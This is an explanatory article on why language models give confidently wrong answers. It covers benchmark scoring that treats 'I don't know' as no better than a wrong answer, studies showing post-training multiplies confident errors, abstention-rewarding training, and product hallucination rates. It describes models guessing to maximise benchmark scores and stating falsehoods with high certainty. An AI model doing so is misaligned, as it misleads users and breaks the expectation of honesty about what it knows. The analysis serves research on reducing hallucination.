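Post-training could teach a model to abstain on facts it has not learned. OpenAI argues in a paper that the usual tests discourage this because they score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it surveyed score answers this way, including GPQA and SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, gives "I don't know" partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank it below an answer that contains hallucinations.

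The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The effect on three answers is:

| Confidence target | Penalty | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 95% chance |
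|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

Abstaining scores 0, so a model should give the 60% answer only if the target is below 0.6. (The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

The calculation proves which behaviour earns the most points. It does not measure how strongly developers train their models towards these benchmarks, or how much fabrication would disappear if the scoring changed. Some tests already penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis's net score, which runs from −100 to 100, deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. It is 0 when right and wrong answers are equally common, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

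### Confident errors before and after post-training

To measure how post-training changes confidence, Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models answered 22,267 questions with greedy decoding. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The researchers counted an error as confident if the model's average token probability was at least 0.95.

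The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, give the percentage of all confident answers that were wrong:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Wrong, base | Wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
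| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors increased partly because post-trained models are confident more often in general, and they also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many confident right answers. But confident wrong answers increased far more, so high confidence became a much weaker sign that an answer was true. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false.

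The paper's tables are inconsistent. Another table lists 92 confident errors for Qwen3-8B before post-training and 924 after it, a tenfold increase rather than a 35-fold one. The main results also show post-trained models as less accurate than base models, while a breakdown by question set shows them as more accurate. Confident errors increase after post-training throughout, so the direction of the change is better established than its size for any one model.

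Another weakness is that the measure of confidence, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, favours long answers. If every token after the first is certain, a three-token answer reaches 0.95 only when its first token has a probability of at least 86%. A ten-token answer needs only 60%, even though the model may be choosing between two names at that first token.

The prompts asked only for a name, which left little room for "I don't know". The experiment therefore measures how confident models are when they have to answer, not how often they would choose to answer.

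### How much comes from the chat format

Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. To separate this format from the training, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models a bare question without the markers:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
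| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With a bare question, confident errors were still 4.1 to 13.7 times as common as in the base models. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.) Removing the chat format eliminated 85% of the additional errors in LLaMA, 66% in Qwen and 49% in Mistral. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's parameters explain most of the increase, but their counts support this only for Mistral.

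A comparison of successive training stages gives stronger evidence that training contributes. The developers of Tülu 3, a model based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, published a version after each stage, and answers stayed about three tokens long throughout:

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Wrong, share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
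| Imitating example answers | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| Rewards for answers that a program can check | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Confident errors increased at every stage. The entropy of the model's first token also fell from 3.6 to 1.9, a sharpening similar to what a lower temperature would produce. A post-trained model at T = 1 can therefore behave like a base model at a lower temperature, except that training can also change which answer ranks first.

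### Whether a higher temperature finds the truth

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors by two post-trained models and sampled ten new answers to each question. The results at each temperature were:

| | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, same wrong answer | 94.2% | 82.6% | 68.4% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-7B, right answer | 1.2% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, same wrong answer | 96.1% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 49.5% |
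| Qwen3-8B, right answer | 0.8% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 10.8% |

At T = 0.7, about 70% of the errors stayed the same, and at most 7.1% of the new answers contained the truth. Raising the temperature to 1 replaced more of the errors, but mostly with other wrong answers.

Greedy decoding got these questions wrong, so accuracy starts at zero and can only rise. Fastowski and colleagues instead used questions that greedy decoding got right. Neither experiment measures the effect of temperature on an ordinary mix of questions.

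The figures for T = 1 are surprisingly low. A three-token answer with an average confidence of 0.95 has a probability of 86%, so sampling at T = 1 should produce it at least that often. Longer answers or a strict rule for counting repeats might explain why fewer than half of the errors recurred.

On PopQA, which covers obscure subjects, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in a Qwen model. On TriviaQA, where the subjects are more familiar, the median ranks were 6 and 5. A moderately higher temperature rarely leads the model to sample a token ranked 42nd, and many wrong tokens rank above it.

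### Why disagreement stops working as a warning

Semantic entropy flags a question when sampled answers differ in meaning, so it cannot detect an error repeated across samples. Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The two figures appear without a table or details of the questions, and they probably overstate how badly the method does in general. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790 also came from post-trained models. Testing only confident answers removes most cases in which disagreement would have given a warning.

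Some information about the errors remains inside the model. Among confident answers, Huang and colleagues found that the entropy of the final token probabilities separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen, compared with 0.535 and 0.516 for agreement among ten samples. Rejecting the fifth of Mistral's confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from 74.6% to 77.7%.

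### Defences without retraining

Huang and colleagues also tested five defences that leave the model unchanged: a prompt that invites abstention, self-correction, a vote among samples, DoLa (which contrasts the model's layers), and an entropy limit. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the confident correct answers.

This ceiling depends heavily on the 97% requirement. Prompting Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" when unsure removed 74.8% of its confident errors but kept only 65.2% of its right answers. The test contained 600 of each, so the prompt removed 449 errors and lost 209 right answers. That could be a good trade for a user who prefers no answer to a wrong one. The same prompt removed only 5.0% of the confident errors in LLaMA-3.1-8B. On a version of Tülu 3, self-correction turned nearly all the right answers into abstentions.

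Supplying the missing fact helped much more. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a text containing the right answer, it corrected 57% of its confident errors, allowing for differences in format. It still got another 32% wrong.

### A limit on confidence during training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If g is the gap between them, measured against the original model, the loss is −ln σ(g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to σ(−g), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. It never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even when the model has no knowledge to support it.

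Huang and colleagues changed the loss so that the force disappears once the gap reaches

M₀ × exp(−γ × E / ln V)

where E is the original model's entropy at the first token, V is the size of its vocabulary, and M₀ and γ are constants. With M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the limit is 3.8 when the model is certain and 2.3 when its entropy is half the maximum. Less certain models therefore stop widening the gap sooner.

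Mistral-7B-Instruct had 1,615 confident errors before this additional training. The table gives the results after different numbers of passes through the training examples:

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, limited DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, limited DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
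| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The largest reduction relative to ordinary DPO, 35.3%, came after eight passes, when ordinary DPO had already added many confident errors. Compared with the model before this training, the limited version had only 3% fewer confident errors at that point and 8% fewer after ten passes. The method mainly prevented new confident errors and left most existing ones in place.

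### Confident errors about facts a model knows

Rare facts cannot explain all confident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) found that models also give wrong answers with high certainty to questions whose answers they know. The same errors recurred in different settings, so they were not random, and existing remedies did little to reduce them.

*HACK* (2025) found that models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These percentages exclude errors due to missing knowledge, so they don't measure how often models are confidently wrong overall. Models also had low certainty in many correct answers, so a strict confidence threshold would reject some of them while still accepting some false answers.

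This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that confident errors tend to recur, but it means that missing knowledge explains these errors less fully. If a model knows a fact but still ranks a wrong answer first, a different prompt may recover the fact, while lowering the temperature only makes the wrong answer more likely.

### Training for accuracy and training for abstention

Preference training can increase or reduce false statements, depending on whether the preferences favour accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues (2023) used DPO on pairs of texts, preferring the one with the larger share of true statements. They estimated that share either by checking statements against Wikipedia or from the model's own confidence. Compared with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, their model's error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower on medical questions.

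OpenAI cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which training on unfamiliar information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly by using the scoring rule with a confidence target. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 questions, 60% on another 30 and 5% on the last 30. If training succeeds perfectly, the results would be:

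| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| 3 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

A penalty of 1 removes two thirds of the wrong answers and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. A penalty of 3 removes nearly all the wrong answers, but also 18 right ones on questions where the model had a fair chance of being correct. The larger penalty would look better in a study that reported only the fall in fabrication, and omitting the penalty would look best in one that reported only accuracy.

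Another approach rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which OpenAI also cites, used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns an average of 0.09, while stating 100% earns −0.4. The model still gains by answering, but software can use the stated confidence to withhold the answer.

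Such training can change which answer is most probable, which temperature cannot do. In the earlier birthday example, one invented date had a probability of 5% and "I don't know" had 4%, so greedy decoding always gave the invented date. If training makes "I don't know" the most probable answer, greedy decoding abstains instead.

### Why products guess at such different rates

Current products differ widely in how often they guess. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort had a hallucination rate of 51% in the test by Artificial Analysis. Two versions of Gemini 4 had a rate of 4% on the revised question set that Artificial Analysis introduced in October. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so 51% does not mean that GPT-6 Astra got half of all questions wrong.

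A low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it got about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

The leading models have improved considerably in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above 0. It led because it guessed less, while the models from OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did mainly because they were more accurate. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the progress.

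Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. The rate in the independent test was 51%. Both tests still show an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 9.4% in OpenAI's revised figures.

Readers cannot tell from these differences which kind of training reduces guessing, because the products differ in size, training text, post-training, hidden instructions and decoding settings, and the companies do not publish enough detail to separate the effects. A more knowledgeable model also leaves a different, usually harder set of questions unanswered, which can change its rate even if its willingness to guess stays the same. A controlled test would train copies of one model with different rewards for abstention,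 then report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each copy at the same temperature.
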